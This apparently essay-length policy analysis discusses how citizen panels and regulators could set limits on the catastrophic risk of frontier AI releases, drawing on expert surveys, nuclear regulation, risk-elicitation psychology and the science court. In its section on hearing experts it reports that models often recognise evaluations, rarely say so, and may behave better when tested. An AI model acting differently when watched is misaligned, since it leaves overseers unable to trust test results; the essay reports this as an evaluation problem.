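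Experts are reluctant to leave the decision to companies. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues had 166 experts rate statements about AI thresholds in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
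| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| AI companies should check whether models exceed them | 0.79 |
| Government bodies should check | 0.89 |
| Accredited third parties should check | 1.28 |

The panels in this survey would include companies, governments and campaigners, so the third row does not show support for sortition. The experts rated public input at only 0.66, below input from AI companies (1.12) and from the people most affected by the risks (1.04). For a risk of extinction, the public and the people most affected are the same. Some experts worried that the public lacks technical knowledge, which is a better objection to having it set capability thresholds than to having it set a risk limit.

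The experts gave their highest rating, 1.56, to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. But they were evenly balanced, at 0.00, on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates. Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

Raman and colleagues recount that 16 AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Each company sets its own thresholds. The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed on November 30 that labs agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards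 to pass each one. These are capability thresholds, so someone would still have to decide how much risk an adequate safeguard may leave.

The proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, judges models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 predicts the next word about as well as a guess among eight equally likely words, and a lower score is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026), which gives Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offers to collaborate. Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Such training can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting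 text.

Few panel members would have a useful opinion on the right perplexity, but they could still decide what level the safeguards must keep risk below. That decision would remain valid if experts had to replace perplexity with another measure.

### How small risks add up

Suppose developers release 24 frontier models a year, and panels approve each one at a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is:

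1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁴ ≈ 0.24%

If 24 releases a year each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the combined risk for the year would be about 1 in 400. For the whole year's risk to stay at 1 in 10,000, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 240,000.

| Risk per release | Total over one year (24 releases) | Total over ten years (240 releases) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 240,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
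| 1 in 2.4 million | 0.001% | 0.01% |

If 24 panels each judged one release, every panel could make a defensible decision, yet together they could accept a total risk that none of them would have approved. A panel that set a yearly limit on risk would avoid this. Its limit could also cover internal deployment and the theft of models, which a verdict on public release does not cover.

The sum assumes that each release adds a separate risk. The true total would be lower if 24 models all offered a terrorist much the same help, because the last would add little. It would be higher if models from different companies could be combined to do things that none could do alone.

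A limit for each release is also easy to get around. A company whose upgrade carried a 1 in 2,500 risk could split it into four smaller ones at about 1 in 10,000 each. Under a yearly limit, it would gain nothing by splitting the upgrade, but someone would have to divide the year's allowance among companies. If the regulator served whoever applied first, companies would rush to release early in the year. Equal shares would give an allowance to companies with nothing worth releasing, and an auction would favor the richest.

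British regulators also had to choose between limiting the risk of a whole nuclear program and limiting the risk of each plant. In a 1988 report, the Health and Safety Executive concluded that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a considerable accident would be just tolerable for a whole program of reactors. Divided equally among 20 reactors, that would have allowed each a 1 in 200,000 chance. The report's 1992 edition went back to a limit for each plant. It acknowledged that there must be some maximum number of reactors, but nobody knew how risky future designs would be, and competing utilities would propose stations one at a time. AI developers also propose releases one at a time, but the British limit was for an accident that might kill hundreds of people rather than billions.

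### Unreliable estimates

Nuclear engineers have decades of operating data, and their estimates of accident risk still change a lot. Two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, have the same design and owner. Engineers first estimated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, and later that it was only twice as likely (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). Estimates for AI are probably less reliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from.

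Testing can measure only part of the risk. If a safeguard withstands n independent attacks without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 240,000 would therefore take about 720,000 attacks. A developer might be able to run that many attacks on a safeguard, but it can't estimate the risk of catastrophe from a release in the same way, because it can't repeat the release 720,000 times.

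A sign-off panel can refuse a release simply because the evidence is poor. A panel that sets a limit can get much the same protection by deciding how sure the regulator must be that a release meets it. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. For instance, if estimates may be too low by a factor of ten, the regulator could approve only releases with an estimated risk below a tenth of the limit, or 1 in 2.4 million here. The panel should choose the size of the margin, because it determines how much benefit people give up to guard against mistakes.

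*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that limits inform decisions but not determine them while risk estimates remain unreliable. This is sensible, but if a regulator may set the citizens' limit aside whenever it doubts the estimates, the limit is only advice. Dutch authorities have to justify their decisions about industrial sites regardless of whether the risk is above or below the threshold. An AI regulator could have the same duty, and also need the legislature's consent to allow a release above the limit.

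### Gaming and inconsistency

A limit with real consequences gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. The experts in the survey gave a rating of 1.44 to the concern that companies may downplay risks. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* suggests, as one remedy, having separate assessors estimate each step toward a catastrophe, so that none can control the overall estimate. In the pathogen example, one team would estimate how many people would try, and another would estimate how often the safeguards fail. The regulator may also need to make its own estimates, which requires staff as expert as the company's.

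A sign-off panel has no published risk limit for a company to aim just below, but the company can still influence the panel by choosing impressive demonstrations and introducing members to a patient whom the model might cure. A regulator also sees sales pitches, but it sees many and can compare them.

Sign-off panels would also be inconsistent. If 55% of an informed public would approve a model, a random panel of 100 would fail to approve it by majority about 18% of the time. If two companies submitted identical models to separate panels, they would get different verdicts about 30% of the time. Using the same panel for every release would be more consistent, but it would soon stop being a group of ordinary citizens.

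### Routine approval

If a panel has to approve each release, approval could become a formality after a few dozen. Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per release, but the true risk is 1 in 100. A year with 24 releases would still have a 79% chance of passing without a catastrophe. Panel members would then see little reason to refuse the next model, even though a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000.

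Choosing new panel members for each release would make them less likely to approve out of habit, but it would take 2,400 people a year and cause delay. A regulator that applies a fixed limit can also get into the habit of approving, especially if its staff hope to work for the companies later, but outsiders can at least check its decisions against the limit.

### Limits that are too vague or too narrow

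A panel might rule only that the risk must be "negligible", which would leave the regulator to choose a numerical limit. Organizers could prevent this by having members vote on hypothetical releases with stated risks and benefits. Experts would then draft a limit that fits the votes, and the members would confirm or correct it before the panel disbands.

A numerical risk limit can also leave out things people care about. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing risks, protecting people* recounts that such activities had caused few deaths, and that Britain normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. But officials proposed licensing companies that run adventure activities, and a public consultation supported the proposal. People expected a very high standard of care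 from anyone in charge of children, regardless of the statistics. A panel on AI might similarly want conditions that can't be expressed as a probability, such as making a named executive personally responsible for each release.

### Citizens set the limit and review the record

The most promising design is a hybrid in which a panel sets the limit, a regulator applies it to each release, and a second panel later reviews the regulator's record. Citizens would do the two tasks that the essay on assemblies gives them, and specialists would do the measuring. The legislature would vote once on the limit rather than on every release that stayed within it.

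Unlike the first panel, the second would have real decisions to examine. As at Hinkley Point, it might find that the limit was too loose once it saw what the limit allowed. It should have new members, so that nobody reviews their own work. It would also need access to releases that the regulator refused, so that it could tell whether the limit was too strict.

A review comes too late if the regulator has already allowed a catastrophe, so the second panel should concentrate on smaller failures that show whether the regulator's assumptions were right. Suppose the regulator assumed that 1 in 1,000 people would get past a safeguard, but 1 in 50 did. Even if nobody was hurt, the regulator's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by that route was at least 20 times too low. The panel could require new estimates for every model that relied on the same kind of safeguard.

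Some releases would still need a panel's verdict. The regulator might be unable to tell whether a model was above or below the limit, or might think that an unusually valuable model deserved an exception. If such cases arose twice a year instead of 24 times, a sign-off panel could give each one proper attention, and legislators could vote on each approval. Citizens should also be able to call for a panel, perhaps through a standing group of past panel members, because otherwise the regulator could avoid one by claiming to be certain about a model's risk.

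## Finding out how much catastrophic risk people accept

A panel that sets a risk limit has to produce a number, and few members will arrive with one in mind. Psychologists have found that people often work out such answers on the spot, using whatever information is in the question. Designers should therefore ask the question in several ways and check whether the answers roughly agree.

Suppose a release would prevent 100,000 cancer deaths over ten years but might cause a disaster that kills a million people. There are six main ways to find out what chance of disaster people would accept.

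| Method | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Asking for a number | What is the highest chance of the disaster at which you would still allow the release? 1 in ____ |
| Choosing between gambles | Would you allow the release if the chance of the disaster were 1 in 10,000? (Repeat with higher or lower chances.) |
| Willingness to pay | How much extra tax would you pay, once, for safeguards that cut your own risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000? |
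| Risks people already run | How much more do employers pay for jobs with a higher risk of death? (Researchers answer this from records.) |
| Comparison with accepted hazards | An American's chance of dying in traffic this year is about 1 in 8,500. Should the limit for AI be the same, ten times lower or a thousand times lower? |
| Polling before and after deliberation | Any of the survey questions above, in the same words on the first and last days |

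If the disaster would kill a million people and had a 10% chance of happening, the expected deaths would equal the 100,000 lives saved from cancer. A panel member who refuses any chance above 1 in 10,000 will accept only 100 expected deaths in return for those 100,000 lives, so she gives a death in the disaster 1,000 times the weight of a death from cancer. She may have a good reason, such as believing that losing a million people at once would wreck the country, or she may have just picked a number that sounded small. Organizers can find out by showing her the ratio and asking whether she means it.

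### Numbers and gambles

Asking panelists for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept is quick, but the answers are crude. Some people will write zero, a limit no developer of a powerful model could meet. Organizers should ask them whether they would give up the model's benefits to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, to distinguish those who would from those who wrote zero because they dislike the question.

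A few careless answers can also distort the average. If 97 people write one in a million and three write 50%, the average is 1.5%, or 15,000 times what nearly everyone wrote. The median is still one in a million. Careless or insincere answers are a particular problem in online polls that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. Even with a good sample, the numbers people type are reliable only to about the nearest power of ten.

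Choosing between gambles is easier, since members only have to say yes or no to a stated risk. A member who accepts 1 in 100,000 and refuses 1 in 10,000 has a limit between the two. Health economists use a similar method to measure how bad an illness is, by asking what risk of death people would accept for a cure.

Designers can also vary several features at once. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed people two proposed regulations side by side and asked which they preferred. One proposal might aim to protect people from harm and the other to promote innovation. A panel could use the same format, with a probability, a number of deaths and a benefit in each option. With enough choices, a statistician could estimate how much extra risk people accept for each extra life saved. This fails for members who always pick the safer option, because their choices show only that their limit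 is below the lowest risk on offer.

### Willingness to pay

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, applies that figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, a person would pay $100,000 (1% of $10 million) to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. The same person would pay $1,000 for the 1 in 10,000 reduction in the table.

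Jones finds that spending 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile under his main assumptions, even if nobody cares about future generations. When he varies the assumptions, the average worthwhile spending is 8.1% of GDP, but spending nothing is best in about a third of the simulations, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

These answers are useful for deciding how much developers should spend on safeguards, but they're a poor guide to whether a developer may impose the risk at all. Willingness to pay depends on income, so a poor person's safety would count for less. Using it also assumes that the public has to buy safety. If people have a right against imposed risks, as McCarthy argues, it's better to ask how much a developer would have to pay them to accept the risk. People usually ask for far more to give something up than they would pay to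 get it, and some would refuse any sum.

### Risks people already run

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from existing risks and benefits rather than by asking hypothetical questions. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the two. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on an activity or the income it brought them. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit made eight times the risk acceptable.

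Most people exposed to a frontier release would not have chosen it, so by Starr's reasoning the limit should be far stricter than for skiing. But his exact figures are unreliable, because Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalyzed his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how they handled it. Starr also assumed that people accept the risks they live with, which is doubtful because they don't know about many of those risks or can't avoid them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought many were too dangerous. The researchers also asked how many times safer each one would have to be, which is a good question for a panel because members can answer it without starting from a probability.

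No records can show what risk of extinction people accept. Nobody sells insurance against it, and no employer pays extra for it.

Comparisons with familiar hazards are more useful for explaining a number than for choosing one. The chance of dying in traffic helps members understand what 1 in 8,500 means, but that doesn't mean they should accept the same chance from AI. Drivers benefit from taking their risk, and a car crash doesn't kill everybody. The choice of hazard also affects members' answers, since the same AI risk looks large beside lightning and small beside smoking. Organizers should show at least one hazard for each power of ten.

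### Asking again after the hearings

Polling before and after deliberation shows whether the evidence changed anyone's mind, but not whether the change was an improvement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a Harvard talk in March. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

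Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

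The audience had chosen to attend, the main speaker argued for one side, and there was no comparison group. Still, an hour was enough to change newcomers' answers a lot, and most panel members will be newcomers. A panel should have a comparison group that answers the questions twice without attending, and ideally a second panel that hears the witnesses in a different order. The Harvard questions would also need finer answer bands, because the lowest, "under 5%", covers both 1 in 25 and one in a billion.

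### How answers go wrong

People find it hard to tell tiny probabilities apart. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told separate groups that a chemical plant posed a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups rated the plant about equally dangerous. People told the risks apart only when they had plenty of context, such as detailed comparisons with car accidents. In experiments on insurance, some people treat a very small risk as zero and pay nothing, while others pay many times the expected loss, so the average payment doesn't describe either group.

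The number of deaths may also have little effect on people's answers. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have responded to the image of a bird covered in oil more than to the number of birds. When the question is about human lives, answers can depend on the share saved. In a 1997 study, people thought that saving 4,500 refugees was more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. If a panel member gives the same limit for a thousand deaths and a million, organizers should suspect that she is reacting to the word "disaster" and not to the number.

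Slovic found that the more people dread a hazard, the riskier they judge it and the more strictly they want it regulated. People tend to dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and potentially catastrophic. Nuclear power scored high on dread, and medical X-rays much lower. It is reasonable to care whether people chose a risk and whether anyone can stop it once it starts, so not all of this is bias. Dread is a problem when it makes people overestimate the probability of harm, so organizers should ask panel members to assume the stated probability is right and then explain what else worries them.

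The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people judge it. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1 in 125 over an 80-year life, which sounds much worse. In a 1978 study, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the tiny risk of death on a single car trip and others the equivalent risk over a lifetime of driving. Among those told the risk per trip, 54% supported compulsory seat belts, compared with 78% of those told the lifetime risk.

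Irrelevant numbers can influence answers too, an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A list of gambles that starts at 1 in 100 will probably produce a laxer limit than one that starts at 1 in a billion. Quoting the British nuclear limit at the start would also anchor members.

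People also tend to see a technology as either good and safe or bad and dangerous. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, and found a strong negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in both groups. The experts gave more weight to benefits when they judged a use of AI overall. In earlier experiments on technologies such as nuclear power, telling people that the benefits were high made them think the risks were lower. Panel members should still see the benefits as well as the risks, because nobody has a reason to accept a risk in return for nothing, but the probability of harm should be held fixed.

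### One large accident or many small ones

A panel that sets risk limits by accident size has to decide whether 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 separate deaths. A designer might ask panel members whether the government should fund a program that prevents one accident with 100 deaths or one that prevents 100 accidents with one death each. The Dutch rule for industrial sites gives deaths in large accidents much more weight.

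Slovic's ratings seem to support this, since people want stricter control of hazards with more potential for catastrophe. But those hazards also tend to be unfamiliar, involuntary and hard to control, so the ratings don't show whether the number of deaths per accident matters by itself. Similarly, a 2006 Japanese study by Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found that people would pay more per expected death to prevent nuclear disasters than to prevent routine deaths from fossil fuels, but this was partly because of the word "nuclear".

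Researchers who separated the size of accidents from their other features have found little aversion to large accidents. In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked Londoners about deaths on the Underground. Most did not want to give 25 or 30 deaths in one accident more weight than the same number in separate accidents. They did want more spent on preventing a death on the Underground than one on the roads. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (2010), Christoph Rheinberger had ordinary people and hazard experts choose between prospects with one to 100 possible deaths. Neither group showed any aversion to the larger accidents.

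Wording can even reverse the preference. Tversky and Kahneman told people in 1981 that a disease was expected to kill 600. When they described the options by lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described them by deaths, 78% preferred a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die to the certain death of 400. Most people avoided the risk of 600 deaths under the first description and accepted it under the second.

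The evidence is against assuming that the public wants a stricter limit per death for an accident that kills 100. But it doesn't cover a million deaths, which might stop a country from functioning, or extinction, which many people judge differently once they consider the long term. A panel should therefore answer separately for each scale of harm, using both wordings.

### What a doubling of consumption would justify

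Another approach is to calculate how much risk a person with ordinary preferences ought to accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts from the value of a year of life in the United States, about $250,000. That is about six times average annual consumption there, which is around $40,000. He sets the value of being dead at zero.

Suppose AI either kills everyone at once or permanently doubles everyone's consumption. Jones doesn't work through this case, but the answer follows from his assumptions. If u(1) is a person's well-being at today's consumption and u(2) is her well-being after it doubles, the highest risk she should accept is:

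δ = 1 − u(1) / u(2)

Today's well-being is 6 units. Well-being at twice today's consumption, u(2), depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 units. Higher relative risk aversion means that extra consumption loses its value faster. When relative risk aversion is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 units, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before.

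| Assumption | Well-being now | After consumption doubles | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 6 | 6.69 | 10.4% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.7% |
| Relative risk aversion of 3 | 6 | 6.375 | 5.9% |

Jones's own scenarios give a wider range. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable one-time risk would be 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with a risk aversion of 2 and 1.9% with a risk aversion of 3. If AI also halved ordinary death rates, the limit at a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because longer life compensates for a risk of death much better than extra money does. A designer who quotes one of these figures should quote the others.

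The risk people should accept also falls as their wealth rises. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average should accept a 17% risk in exchange for doubling their consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 3.7%. A panel with too few poor members might therefore set a limit that is too strict by its own country's standards. But a developer could exploit the difference by seeking approval from desperate people.

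All these figures are far above industrial limits. A 7.7% risk is about 7,700 times the British benchmark for new nuclear stations, which is 1 in 100,000 a year. Part of the gap arises because the 7.7% is a one-time risk, while the benchmark is yearly. Over 40 years, the benchmark adds up to 1 in 2,500, and a 7.7% risk is about 190 times that.

The size of the benefit explains much of the rest. If a nuclear plant raised its neighbors' consumption by 0.01%, or $4 a year, rather than doubling it, logarithmic utility would justify a one-time risk of only about 1 in 60,000. A single AI release is also unlikely to double consumption, so a panel judging one release shouldn't use a risk figure meant for a transformation of the whole economy.

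The calculation also gives the level of risk at which a person would be no better off with AI than without it. Regulators don't normally let an industry impose so much risk that it cancels out the benefit. They ask how low a well-run plant can keep the risk, and British operators must reduce it below the upper limit when they can do so at a reasonable cost. If developers could deliver the same gains ten years later at a hundredth of the risk, few people would accept a 7.7% risk now. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better while the risk is still falling.

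The figures may be wrong even for a self-interested person. Jones derives the value of life from the $10 million that agencies use for small risks, but people tend to demand disproportionately more compensation for large ones. Many would refuse to double their income in exchange for a 1 in 13 chance of death. His model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, which would justify stricter limits.

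Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what probability of AI catastrophe a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for faster growth. Such models are useful for checking whether a panel member's answers are consistent, but economists choose the preferences that go into them, so the models can't replace asking people.

### What AI surveys have measured

Surveys of the public have mostly measured concern, which is different from how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. A parent may be very concerned about losing a child even if the chance is only 1%. Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% and still runs a company that builds it, so a high estimate doesn't imply a low tolerance.

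The best-known recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports that 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Roser describes this as 73% believing there is a risk, but Quinnipiac didn't ask for a probability. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, but "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

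Concern also changes with politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. If tolerance for risk changed in the same way, a panel's limit could depend on which party was in power when it met.

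People worry more about AI's present harms than about catastrophe. In experiments by a University of Zurich team, described in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe raised fears of it, but bias and job losses still worried people more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilizing people. That finding is useful to campaigners, but people who aren't moved by a message about extinction may still find the risk unacceptable.

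A survey for the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) came closer to what a panel needs. Respondents rated how likely advanced AI was to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards and chose how developers should proceed.

| Survey | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Concern | 73% concerned about human survival |
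| University of Zurich, published April 2025 | Over 10,000 people in the US and UK | Concern | More worry about present harms than future catastrophe |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, June 2025 | About 2,000 people in each of five countries | Importance | AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a talk | Estimated probability | Median rose to 60–80% |
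| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Estimated probability | Two-thirds put significant harm at 61% or more |
| Same survey | Same sample | Preferred policy | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever |

None of these researchers asked for the highest risk people would accept in return for stated benefits, and no other national survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The question behind the 64% figure comes nearest, but it didn't specify how much doubt a proof of safety may leave. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's top priority. The median answer was 30%, but someone who gave that answer wouldn't necessarily let a company run a 29% risk.

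In the polling firm's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the wording of one question probably confused some respondents. People rated possible consequences of superhuman AI on a scale from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad". For human extinction, 66% chose "good" and 23% chose "bad". Some of the 23% probably meant that extinction would be bad, not that it was a bad reason to hold back.

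In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks separately. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic ones but more damaging. A panel also needs to consider likelihood and impact separately, and then to be asked what level of risk is acceptable.

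### A question sequence for a panel

Members should answer these questions privately, before anyone at their table can influence them:

1. How likely do you think this disaster is? Give a number and say how sure you are.
2. Now assume that experts have established the risk, whatever you just answered. Here are the benefits, who gets them, who bears the risk, and what would happen if the release waited five years. Would you allow it at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year? (A computer picks the starting risk at random and moves up or down by factors of ten.)
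3. Would your answer change if the disaster killed a thousand people, a million, or everyone?
4. Your answers imply this many expected deaths, this lifetime risk and this weight on a disaster death compared with an ordinary one. Do you want to change anything?
5. What is your main reason for stopping where you did?

Members would answer again after the hearings and once more a few weeks later. Organizers should make sure the estimates from the first question don't affect the limit. Otherwise a member who thinks the danger is exaggerated may name a loose limit for that reason alone, and the regulator would then discount the danger a second time.

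| Check | Sign of an unstable answer |
|---|---|
| Start half the members at 1 in 100 and half at one in a billion | The two medians differ by more than a factor of ten |
| Give half the risk per year and half the same risk over a lifetime | One half accepts what the other refuses |
| Change the deaths from a thousand to a million | The limit stays the same and the member can't explain why |
| Remove the benefits | The member still accepts the same risk |
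| Offer a lower risk with the same benefits | The member refuses it after accepting a higher one |
| Repeat the questions weeks later, with no new evidence | Many members move by more than a factor of ten |

A 100-member panel is too small to test question wording by giving each half a different version. With 50 people in each half, the shares who accept a given risk would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Organizers should therefore test the wording beforehand on about 2,000 randomly chosen people, also split in half, so that a difference of about 4 points would be enough.

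Members' answers will probably still depend somewhat on where they start. If members who start high settle on 1 in 10,000 and members who start low settle on one in a million, averaging the two would hide the problem. Organizers should show everyone both results, explain that the starting point produced the difference, and have the panel debate which limit it can defend. If the panel still can't choose, it should publish the range and let the legislature pick a number within it by open vote.

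## Hearing experts who disagree

Panel members can say how much risk they would accept without knowing how large the risk is. But to judge a release, or to see what their limit would rule out, they have to believe somebody's estimate of it.

Panel members rely on experts for estimates, and experts also choose which facts to present and how to describe them. A developer's engineer might tell members that a model refused 99% of requests for help with a pathogen. A critic might say that it helped once in every hundred attempts, so someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting help at least once. Both describe the same test, but a member who heard only the engineer might never think of repeated attempts.

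AI experts also disagree unusually widely. Some put the chance of human extinction above 10%, while others call the risk speculative. Many of the people who know a frontier model best work for the company that built it and may own shares in it. Some critics also have a personal stake, because they have built careers on warning about AI.

Even specialists with no stake have trouble checking a model, because recent models often suspect they are being tested and may behave better as a result. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of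 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A witness can therefore report a test result honestly without knowing how the model will behave in use.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a way to settle the scientific part of a political dispute when politicians could not wait for scientists to agree. He distrusted the usual method, an advisory committee, because committee members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. Journalists called his alternative the science court. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces how it developed. By 1975 the procedure had five main features:

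1. Separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, and rule only on the science.
2. Have opposing advocates argue each side, and keep them out of the judging.
3. Let each advocate cross-examine the other.
4. Leave the ruling to scientists from neighboring fields, who can follow the evidence but have no position on it.
5. Publish the findings.

A science court on a power line, for example, could rule on whether the line's electric fields harm people who live nearby, but not on whether to build it.

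In 1976 a White House task force chaired by Kantrowitz worked out the details of the science court. Interested groups would submit cases, and the court would pick advocates from them much as an agency picks contractors. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993), a former member of the task force, thinks its most important addition was to have both sides list the facts they agreed on before they debated the rest. The court would then publish those facts, its findings on the disputed ones, and the questions nobody could yet answer.

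About 250 people came to a public meeting on the plan that September, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organizations had endorsed testing it. Jimmy Carter had supported the idea as a candidate, but his administration had other priorities and did not pursue it.

### Minnesota's power line

The closest to a full test came in western Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their fields. A state agency rejected their claims that the line would harm people's health, and the state supreme court upheld the agency's decision, according to MinnPost (2020). Opponents blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and somebody shot and injured a guard.

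In early 1977 the new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but the two sides never agreed on terms and the court never met. The magazine Rain reported that over 6,500 people gathered to demand that the court also consider whether anyone needed the line, and that construction stop while it heard testimony.

The protesters' demands were reasonable. A hearing limited to safety could have taken away one of their arguments by finding the line safe, but it could not have addressed whether the line was worth building. Critics of AI might likewise refuse to testify before a panel that could discuss only whether a model's safeguards work, especially if the company kept selling the model during the hearings.

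### Objections and replies

The physicist Barry Casper argued that nobody could separate the facts from the values, because choosing which factual questions matter is a political decision. He also thought it would be a mistake to try, since the facts matter only because of the decision people have to make. He added that if the public took part in policy debates earlier, scientists would not need to judge on its behalf.

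Mazur replies that in small trials at universities the separation was easy. People could ask whether leaking chemicals had made residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State, ill without first deciding what to do for them. This answers only part of Casper's objection, because a neutrally worded question can still be chosen for political reasons. For instance, a hearing on whether a model can help make a pathogen leaves out how the model might affect elections. Panel members should therefore help choose the questions.

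The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that the court could find judges without a predisposition or choose advocates fairly. She also warned that people might treat its findings as more certain than the judges intended. Another critic, Richard Talbott, thought that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute would probably already have a firm view on it. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, objected that adversarial hearings aim at fairness more than truth.

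Kantrowitz hoped that judges from neighboring fields would be knowledgeable without being committed to a side. He also said that the threat of a science court alone had brought the two sides together on routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies then changed their advice.

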